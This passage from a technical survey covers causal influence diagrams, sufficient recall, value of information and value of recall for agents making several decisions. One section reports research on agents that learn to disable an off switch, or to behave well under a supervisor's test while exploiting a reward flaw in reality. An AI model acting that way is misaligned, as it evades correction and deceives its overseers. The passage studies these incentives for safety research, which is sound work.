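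Causal influence diagrams follow the limited-memory convention, which suits trained policies because the arrows into each decision can match what the network receives. A decision has no arrows from earlier steps if the network receives only the current camera image, and it has all of them if the network receives the full record of its run.

### The test for sufficient recall

An agent can often solve its decisions one at a time even if it forgets a great deal. What it needs is sufficient recall, which van Merwijk and colleagues define with the same device as s-reachability. Add a node $\Pi_i$ with an arrow into each decision $D_i$, standing for the rule used there. The graph has sufficient recall if the decisions can be put in an order $D_1,\dots,D_n$ such that, for every $i$,

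$$\{\Pi_j : j<i\}\;\perp\;\mathbf{U}(D_i)\;\mid\;\{D_i\}\cup\mathbf{Pa}(D_i).$$

Here $\perp$ means "is d-separated from", $\mathbf{U}(D_i)$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of $D_i$, and $\mathbf{Pa}(D_i)$ is what the agent observes at $D_i$. In words, once the agent has its observations at $D_i$, knowing which rules it followed earlier would give it no further information about the payoffs it can still affect.

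In *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Milch and Koller (2008) use a relevance graph to show which of an agent's decisions are strategically relevant to which others. The agent passes the test exactly when this graph has no cycles.

An agent with perfect recall always passes the test, because an earlier rule $\Pi_j$ is connected to the rest of the graph only through $D_j$, and remembering both $D_j$ and everything observed there blocks every path through that node. An agent can also pass without perfect recall, as the workshop shows.

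Suppose the robot sees $S_2$ at the start of the second shift but has forgotten what it did in the first. Seeing $S_2$ still blocks every path from $\Pi_1$ to $R_2$, as we found in the s-reachability check, so the workshop has sufficient recall without perfect recall.

If the robot can't observe $S_2$, it begins the second shift knowing nothing. The path $\Pi_1 \to D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ is then open, because the only known variable is $D_2$. The first rule is now relevant to the second, because the ordinary method is best if the robot tends to leave the room alone, and the new method if it tends to rearrange the room. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the second rule was already relevant to the first. The relevance graph has a cycle, so sufficient recall fails.

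The robot can get it back by remembering its first action. If we replace the arrow $S_2 \to D_2$ with $D_1 \to D_2$, the known value of $D_1$ blocks the path from $\Pi_1$, and the test passes again.

### Solving the workshop backwards

Sufficient recall matters in practice because it allows a simple method for finding the best policy. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that in a graph with sufficient recall, the last decision in the order has a rule that is best whatever the agent does at its other decisions. One finds that rule, replaces the decision with a chance node that encodes it, and repeats the process for the decision before. They note that without sufficient recall, finding the best policy generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

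They also give a convenient way to find the rule, which is to assume that the agent makes all its other decisions at random. In the workshop, the robot would leave the room alone half the time and rearrange it half the time. Both layouts would then occur, so the best second rule is to use whichever method fits the layout. If we had assumed that the robot always leaves the room alone, any response to a rearranged room would have looked equally good.

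With the second rule settled, $D_2$ becomes a chance node and $D_1$ is the only decision left. As calculated earlier, under that rule leaving the workshop alone earns 2 in total and rearranging it earns 3, so the robot does best by rearranging it.

The remaining diagram has a single decision, so we can apply the single-decision test for an instrumental control incentive. $S_2$ passes because it lies on the path $D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. Comparing rewards gives the same result. Under the optimal policy, the robot uses the new method and earns 3. If $S_2$ instead took the value it would have had under the ordinary method, with $R_1$ still resulting from the new method, the robot would earn 0 in the first shift and 1 in the second. The difference of −2 isn't zero, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on $S_2$, specifically to have the room rearranged.

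This procedure holds the second rule fixed while changing how $S_2$ comes about, and this step can go wrong when there are several decisions. It is safe here because a robot that sees the layout has the same best second rule whatever produced the layout. If $S_2$ is hidden, the step is no longer safe. The best policy is then to use the new method in both shifts, for a total of 3. Putting the room back to standard would lower that total by 3 if the robot kept using the new method, but by only 2 if it could revise its second rule. The incentive exists either way, but its size depends on whether the second rule is held fixed, a choice that doesn't arise in the single-decision definition.

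### The complete criterion for value of information

Value of information is the only incentive concept for which this problem has a full solution, at least for chance variables and graphs with sufficient recall. The criterion applies the single-decision test repeatedly, deleting the arrow from an observation that fails and then testing the smaller graph, until no more arrows can be deleted. The final graph, called the minimal reduction, is the same regardless of the order of deletions.

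Van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem applies to any graph with sufficient recall and any chance variable $X$ with an arrow into a decision $D$. Some assignment of probabilities and payoffs gives $X$ positive value of information for $D$ if and only if the arrow $X \to D$ remains in the minimal reduction. For a variable the agent can't currently see, one first adds the arrow and checks that the graph still has sufficient recall.

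The check must be repeated because one useless arrow can make another observation seem useful. Suppose the workshop has a coloured lamp that affects nothing, and the robot sees it in both shifts. At $D_1$ the lamp passes the check at first because the path lamp $\to D_2 \to R_2$ is open, so the graph allows that the robot might respond to the lamp in the second shift. At $D_2$ the lamp fails, since the robot already sees the layout and the lamp gives no further information about $R_2$. Once the arrow into $D_2$ is removed, the lamp has no path to any reward except through $D_1$, so the arrow into $D_1$ is removed too. Nilsson and Lauritzen show that a single pass is enough if it starts with the last decision and works back, while a pass in another order may leave useless arrows. Shachter also finds the useful observations in reverse order.

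The same procedure shows that perfect recall would add nothing useful to the workshop. If the robot remembers $S_1$ and $D_1$ in the second shift as well as seeing $S_2$, the graph gains the arrows $S_1 \to D_2$ and $D_1 \to D_2$. Neither memory provides further information about $R_2$, so the procedure removes both arrows and returns the original graph. That graph is its own minimal reduction. The procedure keeps $S_2 \to D_2$ because $S_2$ affects $R_2$ directly, and it keeps $S_1 \to D_1$ because $S_1$ affects $R_1$.

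The criterion also gives the right answer in the two-decision coin game. The first look at the coin is worthless there because the agent can look again before naming the side, yet it passes the single-decision test. The iterated version starts at the second decision, where the report is useless to an agent that can see the coin, and deletes the report's arrow. The first decision then no longer affects any payoff, so the first look fails.

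### Why one path no longer proves value

Nilsson and Lauritzen had already proved that the deleted arrows are worthless. It is harder to show that every surviving arrow $X \to D$ is valuable under some payoffs, which requires constructing an example for any graph.

With a single decision, the construction requires what van Merwijk and colleagues call a system, which consists of a directed path from $D$ to a utility node, through which the agent's action affects utility, and an information path from $X$ to the same node, which makes observing $X$ informative. The construction places a random bit on the information path and gives the agent a utility of 1 for an action that matches it. If the information path contains colliders, the agent has to combine several observations to recover the bit. The agent gets a utility of 1 if it sees $X$ and less if it doesn't.

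This fails when $D$ affects the payoff only through a later decision $D'$ that can also see $X$. As in the coin game, the agent can then use $X$ at $D'$ and doesn't need it at $D$. To make $X$ valuable at $D$, the example has to give the agent a reason at $D'$ to relay what it chose at $D$.

That takes two systems. The surviving arrows guarantee that $D'$ has an information path of its own, and the construction uses it as follows:

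1. A fair coin $X$ lands, and two further random bits are hidden in positions 0 and 1.
2. At $D$, the agent picks a position.
3. At $D'$, the agent sees which position it picked and the bit hidden there. It then names a position and a value.
4. It earns 1 if the bit in the named position really has the named value, and another 1 if the named position matches the coin.

The agent must name the position it picked at $D$ to be certain of the payment for a correct bit, since it knows nothing about the other position. That position must also equal $X$ for the agent to be certain of the payment for matching the coin. An agent that sees the coin at $D$ therefore picks the matching position and earns 2.

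If the agent can't see the coin until $D'$, it has to pick a position blindly. Half the time the pick matches and the agent earns 2. Otherwise its best option is to name the matching position and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. The average is therefore 1.75, so seeing the coin at $D$ is worth 0.25, even though the agent sees it later.

Longer chains of decisions need more systems, because a system built for one decision may run through another, which then needs its own incentive. The proof arranges these systems in a tree with the original arrow at the root. Where two systems overlap, it gives each its own copy of the shared nodes so that the systems can't interfere with each other, and then shows that an example on the enlarged graph can be converted into one on the original graph. Because the graph has sufficient recall, the example can be solved from the last decision to the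 first, which shows that each decision must copy what it observes.

### Remembering a past decision

The theorem covers only chance variables, because the criterion can keep unnecessary arrows when the agent observes one of its own earlier decisions. In the graph $D \to D' \to U$ with an added arrow $D \to U$, the arrow $D \to D'$ remains because the action at $D$ directly affects the payoff. But the agent can fix a best action at $D$ in advance and choose the rule at $D'$ to suit it, so it doesn't need to observe $D$ when it decides at $D'$.

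The workshop with $S_2$ hidden is an example of this. A memory of $D_1$ passes the graphical check because $D_1$ affects the unseen layout, but it has no value to the robot. The first shift always begins in the same layout, so the optimal policy fixes the first action, and the robot can plan its second action around that action without remembering it.

### From the graph to the numbers

Like the single-decision tests, the criterion only shows which incentives are possible. In the workshop as first defined, $S_2$ meets the criterion, but its actual value is zero. A robot that sees $S_2$ earns 3, and one that doesn't can also earn 3 by using the new method in both shifts, because it has ensured what the layout is without seeing it.

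A little unreliability changes this. Suppose $S_2 = D_1$ with probability only 0.9, and otherwise the room ends up in the opposite layout. If the robot sees $S_2$, it can use whichever method fits, so trying to rearrange the room earns

$$0 + 0.9\times 3 + 0.1\times 1 = 2.8,$$

compared with $1 + 0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 3 = 2.2$ for trying to leave it alone. If $S_2$ is hidden, the best the robot can do is use the new method twice, which earns $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. The observation is worth 0.1. It pays off only in the tenth of runs in which the attempt to rearrange the room fails, where it lets the robot fall back on the ordinary method and collect 1.

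The following table gives the best total for several kinds of memory.

| What the robot knows in shift 2 | Sufficient recall | Best total, $S_2 = D_1$ always | Best total, $S_2 = D_1$ with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_2$, $D_1$ and $S_1$ | yes | 3 | 2.8 |
| $S_2$ only | yes | 3 | 2.8 |
| $D_1$ only | yes | 3 | 2.7 |
| nothing | no | 3 | 2.7 |

Remembering $D_1$ restores sufficient recall and makes the problem solvable one decision at a time, but it does not increase the total. A robot that knows nothing in the second shift has to choose both actions as a pair. With a reliable layout, neither "ordinary, ordinary" nor "new, new" can be improved by changing only one action.

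A graph only shows what is possible, but that can be enough for a safety argument. van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to a robot that receives a suggested action from a human at each step and may follow or ignore it. They treat the human's behaviour as fixed. The reduction removes no arrows, so the suggestions can have positive value. This supports an earlier informal claim that such a robot can learn what the human wants from the human's orders. The conclusion is the same if the human's actions also change the environment. They added the criterion to pycid, an open-source program for working with influence diagrams.

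### Incentives that still lack a multi-decision test

Van Merwijk and colleagues left instrumental control incentives, value of control and response incentives to future work, and in 2022 none of the three had a complete criterion for several decisions. The value of remembering a past decision and the extension to several agents were also unfinished. A year later, Hammond and colleagues still described incentive criteria as limited to one agent and one decision. They overlooked the new theorem, but their description was accurate for the other concepts.

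No published proof seems to fill the gap for any of the three, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. Later papers mostly add concepts or apply the old test. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives complete single-decision criteria for response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives. An impact incentive covers anything an agent will affect, whether or not it means to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines when an agent intends an outcome, and proves that intention and instrumental control incentives share graphical criteria. The two concepts still differ, because intention concerns why the agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns whether control over the variable would matter to an optimal policy.

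*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shows how researchers work around the gap. It analyses agents that act over many steps, and its theorem states that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent taking an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The proof applies the single-decision criterion to the diagram for that one action, much as we did with $D_1$ after solving $D_2$. This is reasonable as long as one can say how the later decisions behave.

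*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a partial condition for diagrams with several decisions. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable for the sake of an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the variable to the outcome and, at every later decision on the path, the agent has a use for the observation through which the path enters that decision. This condition can rule out an incentive. For example, if an agent's action influences the world only through a message to its later self, and the later self has no use for the message, the agent does not intentionally manipulate anything by that route. In the workshop, the condition rules out nothing because the path $D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ contains no later decision.

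### When sufficient recall fails

Without sufficient recall, reasoning about one decision at a time can be wrong even about which observations to ignore. Milch and Koller illustrate this with a film star who wants to avoid a robot admirer. Both choose between two restaurants on the same night. A week later the star chooses again and would like to pick the same restaurant, but can't remember which it was. On both nights the star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't.

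If the star ignores the sponsorship on one night, using it on the other gains nothing. A method that considers adding back one observation at a time would therefore leave both out, and the star would choose at random each night. Using the sponsorship on both nights is better, because the star then always goes to the sponsor's restaurant, so the two choices agree and the robot still can't predict them. The sponsorship is useful only because it lets a forgetful agent coordinate its decisions.

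Forgetting can also make an agent's own actions worth remembering. Carey and colleagues describe an agent that sees a fair coin at its first decision and has to name the side at its second, when it can no longer see or remember the coin. If it remembers its first action, it can use that action to record the side and earn 1. Otherwise it earns 1/2 on average. Remembering a past decision was worth nothing in the workshop, but it is worth 1/2 here because the first action depends on a random outcome that the agent needs to know at its second decision. The graph lacks sufficient recall because the agent can't infer the side from its first action without knowing the rule it used to choose that action.

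Two simple tests remain valid in such graphs. An observation is worthless if the decision that receives it has no directed path to the payoff, or if it provides no information about the payoff beyond what the other observations provide. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger test in 2020, which uses the fact that an agent following a deterministic policy can work out any of its actions if it knows that action's inputs. The test never marks a useful observation as worthless, but nobody had shown that it finds every worthless one.

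Carey and colleagues prove part of this. Their theorem covers graphs that meet three conditions:

- Every decision has a directed path to the payoff.
- Every observation is d-connected to the payoff, given the decision that receives it and that decision's other observations.
- For every observation $Z$ of a decision $X$, the rule at $X$ is d-connected to the payoff, given all the other decisions and observations and every action that follows from them.

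In such a graph, every observation is valuable under some probabilities and payoffs. This holds for remembered decisions as well as chance variables, so the theorem covers cases that the 2022 result did not. It also shows that one of the requirements in Lee and Bareinboim's test is necessary.

The main difficulty in the proof is that a forgetful agent may use an earlier decision to pass on information that the example is meant to keep scarce. Suppose again that two random bits are hidden in positions 0 and 1, and that a coin determines which of them an intermediate decision sees. The final decision has to name a position and the bit hidden there. If the intermediate decision can send a long enough message, it sends the complete answer, and seeing the coin doesn't help the final decision. The example therefore limits the message to one binary digit. The intermediate decision can then pass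 on the value of the bit but not its position as well, so the final decision has to see the coin to be right every time. Without the coin, no scheme is right more than three times out of four.

Restricting messages doesn't work in every graph. In one of their examples, the agent earns 10.99 if the final decision observes a certain variable and at most 10.95 if it doesn't, because its only other source of information about the variable is a slightly noisy copy. If two more decisions are added to the graph, the agent can encode the variable across those two actions so that comparing them reveals it exactly, and it then earns the new maximum of 11 without the observation. They have no general way to prevent this, and they leave open whether Lee and Bareinboim's test is complete.

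### The value of recall

A graphical test can show that forgetting might lower an agent's utility, but not by how much. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) introduced a measure of this loss, the *value of recall*, which is the gain in utility from giving a player perfect recall. It is never negative for a single decision maker, but it can be in games with several players, where perfect recall sometimes leaves every player worse off.

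Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the single-agent case in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, using decision trees instead of influence diagrams. Each branch of a tree is one possible course of events, and an information set groups the points that the agent can't tell apart. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same set have the same history of its own earlier information sets and actions. Giving the agent perfect recall splits the sets just enough to meet this condition.

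Their measure differs from value of information in a diagram in two ways. It is a ratio, and it doesn't depend on any particular payoffs. If $V(v)$ is the best expected payoff of the forgetful agent when the outcomes pay $v$, and $V^{\mathrm{PR}}(v)$ is the best expected payoff with perfect recall, the value of recall is the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs can produce:

$$\mathrm{VoR}=\sup_{v\ge 0,\;v\neq 0}\frac{V^{\mathrm{PR}}(v)}{V(v)}.$$

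A value close to 1 is thus a guarantee that forgetting costs little whatever the agent's goals turn out to be.

In the workshop, the value of recall is exactly 1 because the only thing the robot could forget is its first action, which it can fix in advance. The value is still 1 when $S_2$ is unreliable and hidden. The robot loses 0.1 in that case because it never saw the layout, and perfect recall wouldn't change that.

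Recall does matter in the following example. Chance picks one of five branches with equal probability. The agent sees which branch it is on, forgets it, and then makes two choices. Each choice looks the same to the agent as a choice on a neighbouring branch that requires the opposite answer. The five branches form a ring, so each conflicts with its two neighbours. An agent that remembers its branch succeeds on all five. A forgetful agent has to use one set of answers for every branch, and because neighbouring branches conflict, those answers can be right on at most two. If each success gives a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 for the remembering agent and 2/5 for the forgetful one, a ratio of 5/2.

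Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall always has this structure. For each plan of the remembering agent, a conflict graph connects two outcomes if no single plan of the forgetful agent could lead to both. Each outcome gets a weight, chosen so that any set of outcomes with no connections between them weighs at most 1 in total. The largest possible total weight over all outcomes is the graph's fractional chromatic number, and the value of recall is the maximum of this number over all plans of the remembering agent. In the ring, each outcome gets weight 1/2, for a total of 5/2.

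Deciding whether the value of recall reaches a given threshold is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which puts it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. A proposed solution to a problem in NP is easy to check, but here even checking is hard, because it requires showing that no plan for the forgetful agent comes close enough to the given plan for the remembering agent. Approximating the value is also hard in general, since getting within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of outcomes is NP-hard. By contrast, the corresponding threshold problem for perfect information, in which an agent with perfect recall gets to see everything, is NP-complete.

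These results assume that the agent is never absent-minded, meaning that it may forget what it did earlier but can always tell that it hasn't already faced its current decision.

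## Two ways of reducing many decisions to one

A modeller can apply the single-decision tests to a policy that acts many times by first reducing the problem to a single decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of doing this in the working group's article. The modeller can hold every decision rule but one fixed, or treat the choice of the whole policy as one decision.

### Holding the other rules fixed

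Fixing a decision's rule turns the decision into a chance node, as it did when we solved the workshop backwards. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues trace this approach to Ross Shachter's work on influence diagrams. In *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (2016), Shachter defines one kind of dependence between variables by assuming that the agent makes every decision optimally with the information it has at the time.

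A modeller could also fix some other rule, and the answer depends on which. The robot's second rule assigns a method to each layout, so there are four deterministic rules to choose from:

| Fixed rule for the second shift | Total if the robot leaves the room alone | Total if it rearranges the room | Layout it has a reason to bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the ordinary method | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | standard |
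| The method that fits | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | rearranged |
| Always the new method | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | rearranged |
| The method that doesn't fit | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | neither |

In the last row the robot still leaves the room alone, but only to get the first reward. The reward for the second shift is zero in either layout, so there is no instrumental control incentive on $S_2$. The graph is the same in all four rows and contains the path $D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$.

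The working group's main objection is that policies do adapt. Suppose an engineer watches a half-trained robot use the ordinary method in every second shift, treats that rule as fixed, and concludes that the robot has a reason to keep the room as it is. If training later teaches the robot to use the method that fits, the incentive reverses. With several agents, an analysis that holds the other agents' policies fixed can even get the sign of a value wrong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who learns that you have more information and becomes more cautious, so that the extra information can leave you worse off.

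### Choosing the whole policy at once

The alternative is to add a single decision node $\Pi$ whose values are complete policies. $D_1$ and $D_2$ become chance nodes, each with an arrow from $\Pi$. Everitt and colleagues consider a single decision enough to model the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process.

The first shift always begins in the standard layout, so a deterministic policy for the robot is a first action plus one of the four second rules. The table therefore lists the totals for all eight policies. The highest total is 3, which the robot gets by rearranging the room and then either using the method that fits or always using the new one. $S_2$ lies on the path $\Pi \to D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, so it passes the test for an instrumental control incentive.

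This approach requires no guess about the second rule, and it works even if the robot can't see $S_2$ and so lacks sufficient recall.

Its drawbacks are that it works only for a single agent and no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. In the workshop, we can work this out for $S_2$ because only the first action affects the second layout. In a run of fifty shifts, the test would find an incentive to control the last layout without showing which of the forty-nine earlier decisions had it.

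The loss matters most when different rewards count for different decisions, for example when each shift is a separate training episode and $R_2$ doesn't count for $D_1$. A diagram with one policy node and both rewards still contains the path through $S_2$, so it shows an incentive that neither decision has.

Value of information also changes meaning. An arrow into $\Pi$ represents what is known when the policy is chosen, before the run begins. An arrow from $S_2$ to $\Pi$ can't represent what the robot sees in the second shift, because $S_2$ is a descendant of $\Pi$, so the arrow would create a cycle. To find the value of observing $S_2$, the modeller would instead have to compare the best policy that can respond to $S_2$ with the best one that can't.

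### When someone overrides the action

The most detailed use of a policy node is a study of agents whose actions someone or something can change after the policy has chosen them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one component to a Markov decision process, the probability

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The component can describe a human who stops a dangerous action, a damaged motor, or errors from compressing the policy to fit on a small chip. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in one situation before allowing it to act in another.

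The decision node is the policy $\Pi$ because the agent doesn't fully control its actions in this setting, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. $\Pi$ and $P_A$ both have arrows into every action. $P_A$ also has an arrow into $\Pi$, because the agent may learn how the override works from interruptions during training.

Langlois and Everitt ask whether a learning algorithm has a response incentive on $P_A$, and they distinguish two forms. With an adversarial state incentive, the agent steers towards states where the override restricts it less, for example by disabling its off switch. With an adversarial policy incentive, it adjusts the policy itself to avoid triggering the override, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector. The graph allows one of these incentives if it has two directed paths from $P_A$ to the same reward, one through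 $\Pi$ and one that avoids it. It allows a policy incentive if the paths meet before the path through $\Pi$ reaches a state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

### What four learning algorithms assume

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get more reward. They make no assumptions about what produces the reward, so the best policy under this method is the one that gets the most reward with the override in place. Both adversarial incentives are possible.

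The other three algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. They update it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of a next action, $R + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, and differ only in the choice of $a'$:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place, after any override.

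$P_A$ doesn't appear in the equations that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa solve. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the values of the optimal policy for an environment without overrides if every action keeps occurring in every state. Neither adversarial incentive is then possible. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for the override of the current action, so it has a state incentive but no policy incentive.

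In the workshop example, suppose that whenever the room is rearranged in the second shift, a supervisor makes the robot use the ordinary method nine times out of ten. A robot that rearranges the room and then chooses the new method earns only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, while leaving the room alone still earns 2. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa still value the rearranged room at 3, as if the robot could always use the new method, so the robot rearranges it. Empirical Sarsa values the rearranged room at 0.3, so the robot leaves the room alone. A robot trained with an evolution strategy also leaves it alone.

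Each of the two shortcuts thus corresponds to a type of learning algorithm. The three value-based methods evaluate the first action by assuming a rule for the second shift, though they don't all assume the same one. The evolution strategy compares whole policies.

Empirical Sarsa doesn't fit into a diagram with one policy node, because it optimises actions separately instead of jointly. Everitt and colleagues add a second node, $\Pi'$, for the policy at later steps. The algorithm may not have a stable solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, the override substitutes action 2. For an agent that always takes action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent would switch to it. Once the agent always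 chooses action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it would switch back. No mixture of actions 1 and 3 is stable either.

### The experiments

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and the environment reverses the agent's choice 10% of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

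Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm for 10 million steps in 100 independent runs. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended in the same policy. The averages in the last column follow from the payoffs and the 10% reversals.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
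| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The three value-based learners began with this behaviour because of how the software broke ties, then learned behaviour that earned less reward. The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy that behaves well under test and, in reality, exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, since their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

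They also used modified versions of two small grid environments that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, the agent may be stopped on its way to a goal unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the way gives a small reward, but after the agent drinks it, 90% of its actions are replaced by random ones. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. The appendix reports 10 runs per algorithm, all with the same outcome, although the plots give the number as 15.

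Whether a learning algorithm ignores interruptions depends on which next action its update assumes. Leike and colleagues had suggested that Q-learning ignores them because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one it follows. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them too, so being off-policy can't be the explanation.

An algorithm that ignores every override will be easy to interrupt but won't learn to avoid damaging itself. A designer can get the desired behaviour in both environments by treating the two overrides differently. If the software records the action the agent chose while drunk, instead of the random one that replaced it, the effect of the whisky becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it can't handle a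 supervisor who examines the policy's behaviour in other states.

Policy-gradient methods don't match any of the four algorithms. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic one, on a one-step choice between actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favours actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left explaining this result to future work.

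*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) gives a partial answer for overrides that depend only on the state. When the override fully replaces the policy's action, that step contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The agent can still learn to seek or avoid overrides, because the scores of its earlier actions include the rewards that follow. In the workshop, for example, the robot could learn in the first shift to avoid a layout in which the supervisor takes over.

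### The objection to the policy node

Kenton and colleagues object to the arrow $P_A \to \Pi$. The agent sees only the state at each step, but arrows into a decision node stand for observations, so a reader could conclude that the agent also knows how the override works. Its decision rule reflects the override because the agent was trained with the override present. The policy is a mechanism, and they write that drawing it as an ordinary variable led to some confusion.

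Their version restores the separate decisions $D_1$ and $D_2$, both belonging to one agent. At each decision, the agent observes only the current state and affects the world through a new chance node, $X_t$, the action actually executed. The override's influence on the policy moves to the mechanised graph, where arrows $\tilde{X}_t \to \tilde{D}_t$ run from the mechanism of the executed action to the decision rule.

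The redrawn graph can also show differences between learning algorithms. In the workshop, introducing the supervisor and retraining changes the first action of a robot trained by an evolution strategy, so its graph needs an arrow $\tilde{X}_2 \to \tilde{D}_1$. The same intervention doesn't change the first action of a robot trained by Q-learning, so this experiment provides no evidence for the arrow in that robot's graph. Kenton and colleagues assume optimal agents, for which the arrow is present.

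When a supervisor tests the whole policy, as in the simulation experiment, what happens to the agent's real action depends on its decision rule for the simulation. This dependence adds an arrow from that decision rule to the mechanism of a chance node, which violates Kenton and colleagues' condition that only decision rules adapt to other mechanisms.

### When the shortcuts are safe

Each shortcut has to meet the condition from Kenton and colleagues that no other mechanism adapts to the hypothetical change used in the test. For the instrumental control incentive on $S_2$, that change is to how the second layout comes about.

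Holding the second rule fixed is safe if the robot sees the layout and the fixed rule is to use whichever method fits, as in the backward solution. Fixing "always the ordinary method" is safe only if training can't revise it, for example because a hard-coded controller runs the second shift. If the robot can't see the layout and training can revise the second rule, no fixed rule is safe in general, because each rule is relevant to the other.

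With a policy node, the decision includes all of the robot's rules, so none of them can adapt separately and the condition applies only to everything else. It holds if the workshop responds to the robot's actions in the same way throughout training, but not if the supervisor tightens the override after studying the robot's policy, or if a second robot learns alongside the first and adjusts its own rule.

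## Splitting the decisions among separate agents

When each of the robot's shifts is a separate training episode, a diagram with a single policy node shows an incentive on $S_2$ that neither decision has. A separate-agents diagram avoids this by assigning the two decisions to different agents with their own utilities, even though one network makes both.

### Multi-agent influence diagrams

Koller and Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams as a compact way to draw games. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines one as an influence diagram with a set of agents, in which each decision and each utility belongs to exactly one agent. Each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own utilities. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected sum, given the other agents'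 policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others.

Their example is a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The company's hiring algorithm observes whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament. The worker wants the job but finds studying unpleasant, especially if lazy, while the company wants hard-working staff. Each decision rule is strategically relevant to the other, because the worker's best choice depends on whether a degree leads to an offer, and the algorithm's best choice depends on which workers get degrees.

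In a diagram of one trained policy, an agent is just a group of decisions that training adjusts for the same rewards. The agents needn't be separate parties with separate interests, as the worker and the company are. Langlois and Everitt likewise use influence diagrams to describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the environment's true causal structure.

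### Own rewards and a shared total

Two agents can divide the shifts in two ways. In an own-reward split, the first agent chooses $D_1$ and receives only $R_1$, while the second chooses $D_2$ and receives only $R_2$. In a shared-reward split, each agent still makes one decision, but both receive $R_1+R_2$. Since a utility node can belong to only one agent, the shared-reward diagram needs a copy of each reward for each agent.

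When each agent receives only its own reward, the first agent gets 1 from the ordinary method and 0 from the new one, so it uses the ordinary method. The second agent then finds the standard layout and also uses the ordinary method. Their total reward is 2, one less than a single agent planning both shifts would earn. No path leads from $D_1$ through $S_2$ to $R_1$, so the first decision has no instrumental control incentive on $S_2$. The single-decision test is safe here, even though the diagram has two agents, because nothing the second agent does can affect $R_1$.

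With a shared total, the path $D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ ends at a utility of the first agent, so the incentive is possible again. The second rule is also relevant to the first again, and the robot's behavior can depend on which equilibrium the two agents reach.

The own-reward split fits a robot trained with a separate episode for each shift, or with a discount factor of 0. The shared-reward split fits training that scores both decisions by the total but can improve only one rule at a time. So a modeller who knows only that there is one agent per decision can't tell whether the agent making the first decision has a reason to control the layout.

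A robot may also change the room without having an incentive to change it. If the new method gave a reward of 2 in the standard room, the own-reward robot would use it and rearrange the room only as a by-product.

### Approval in place of later rewards

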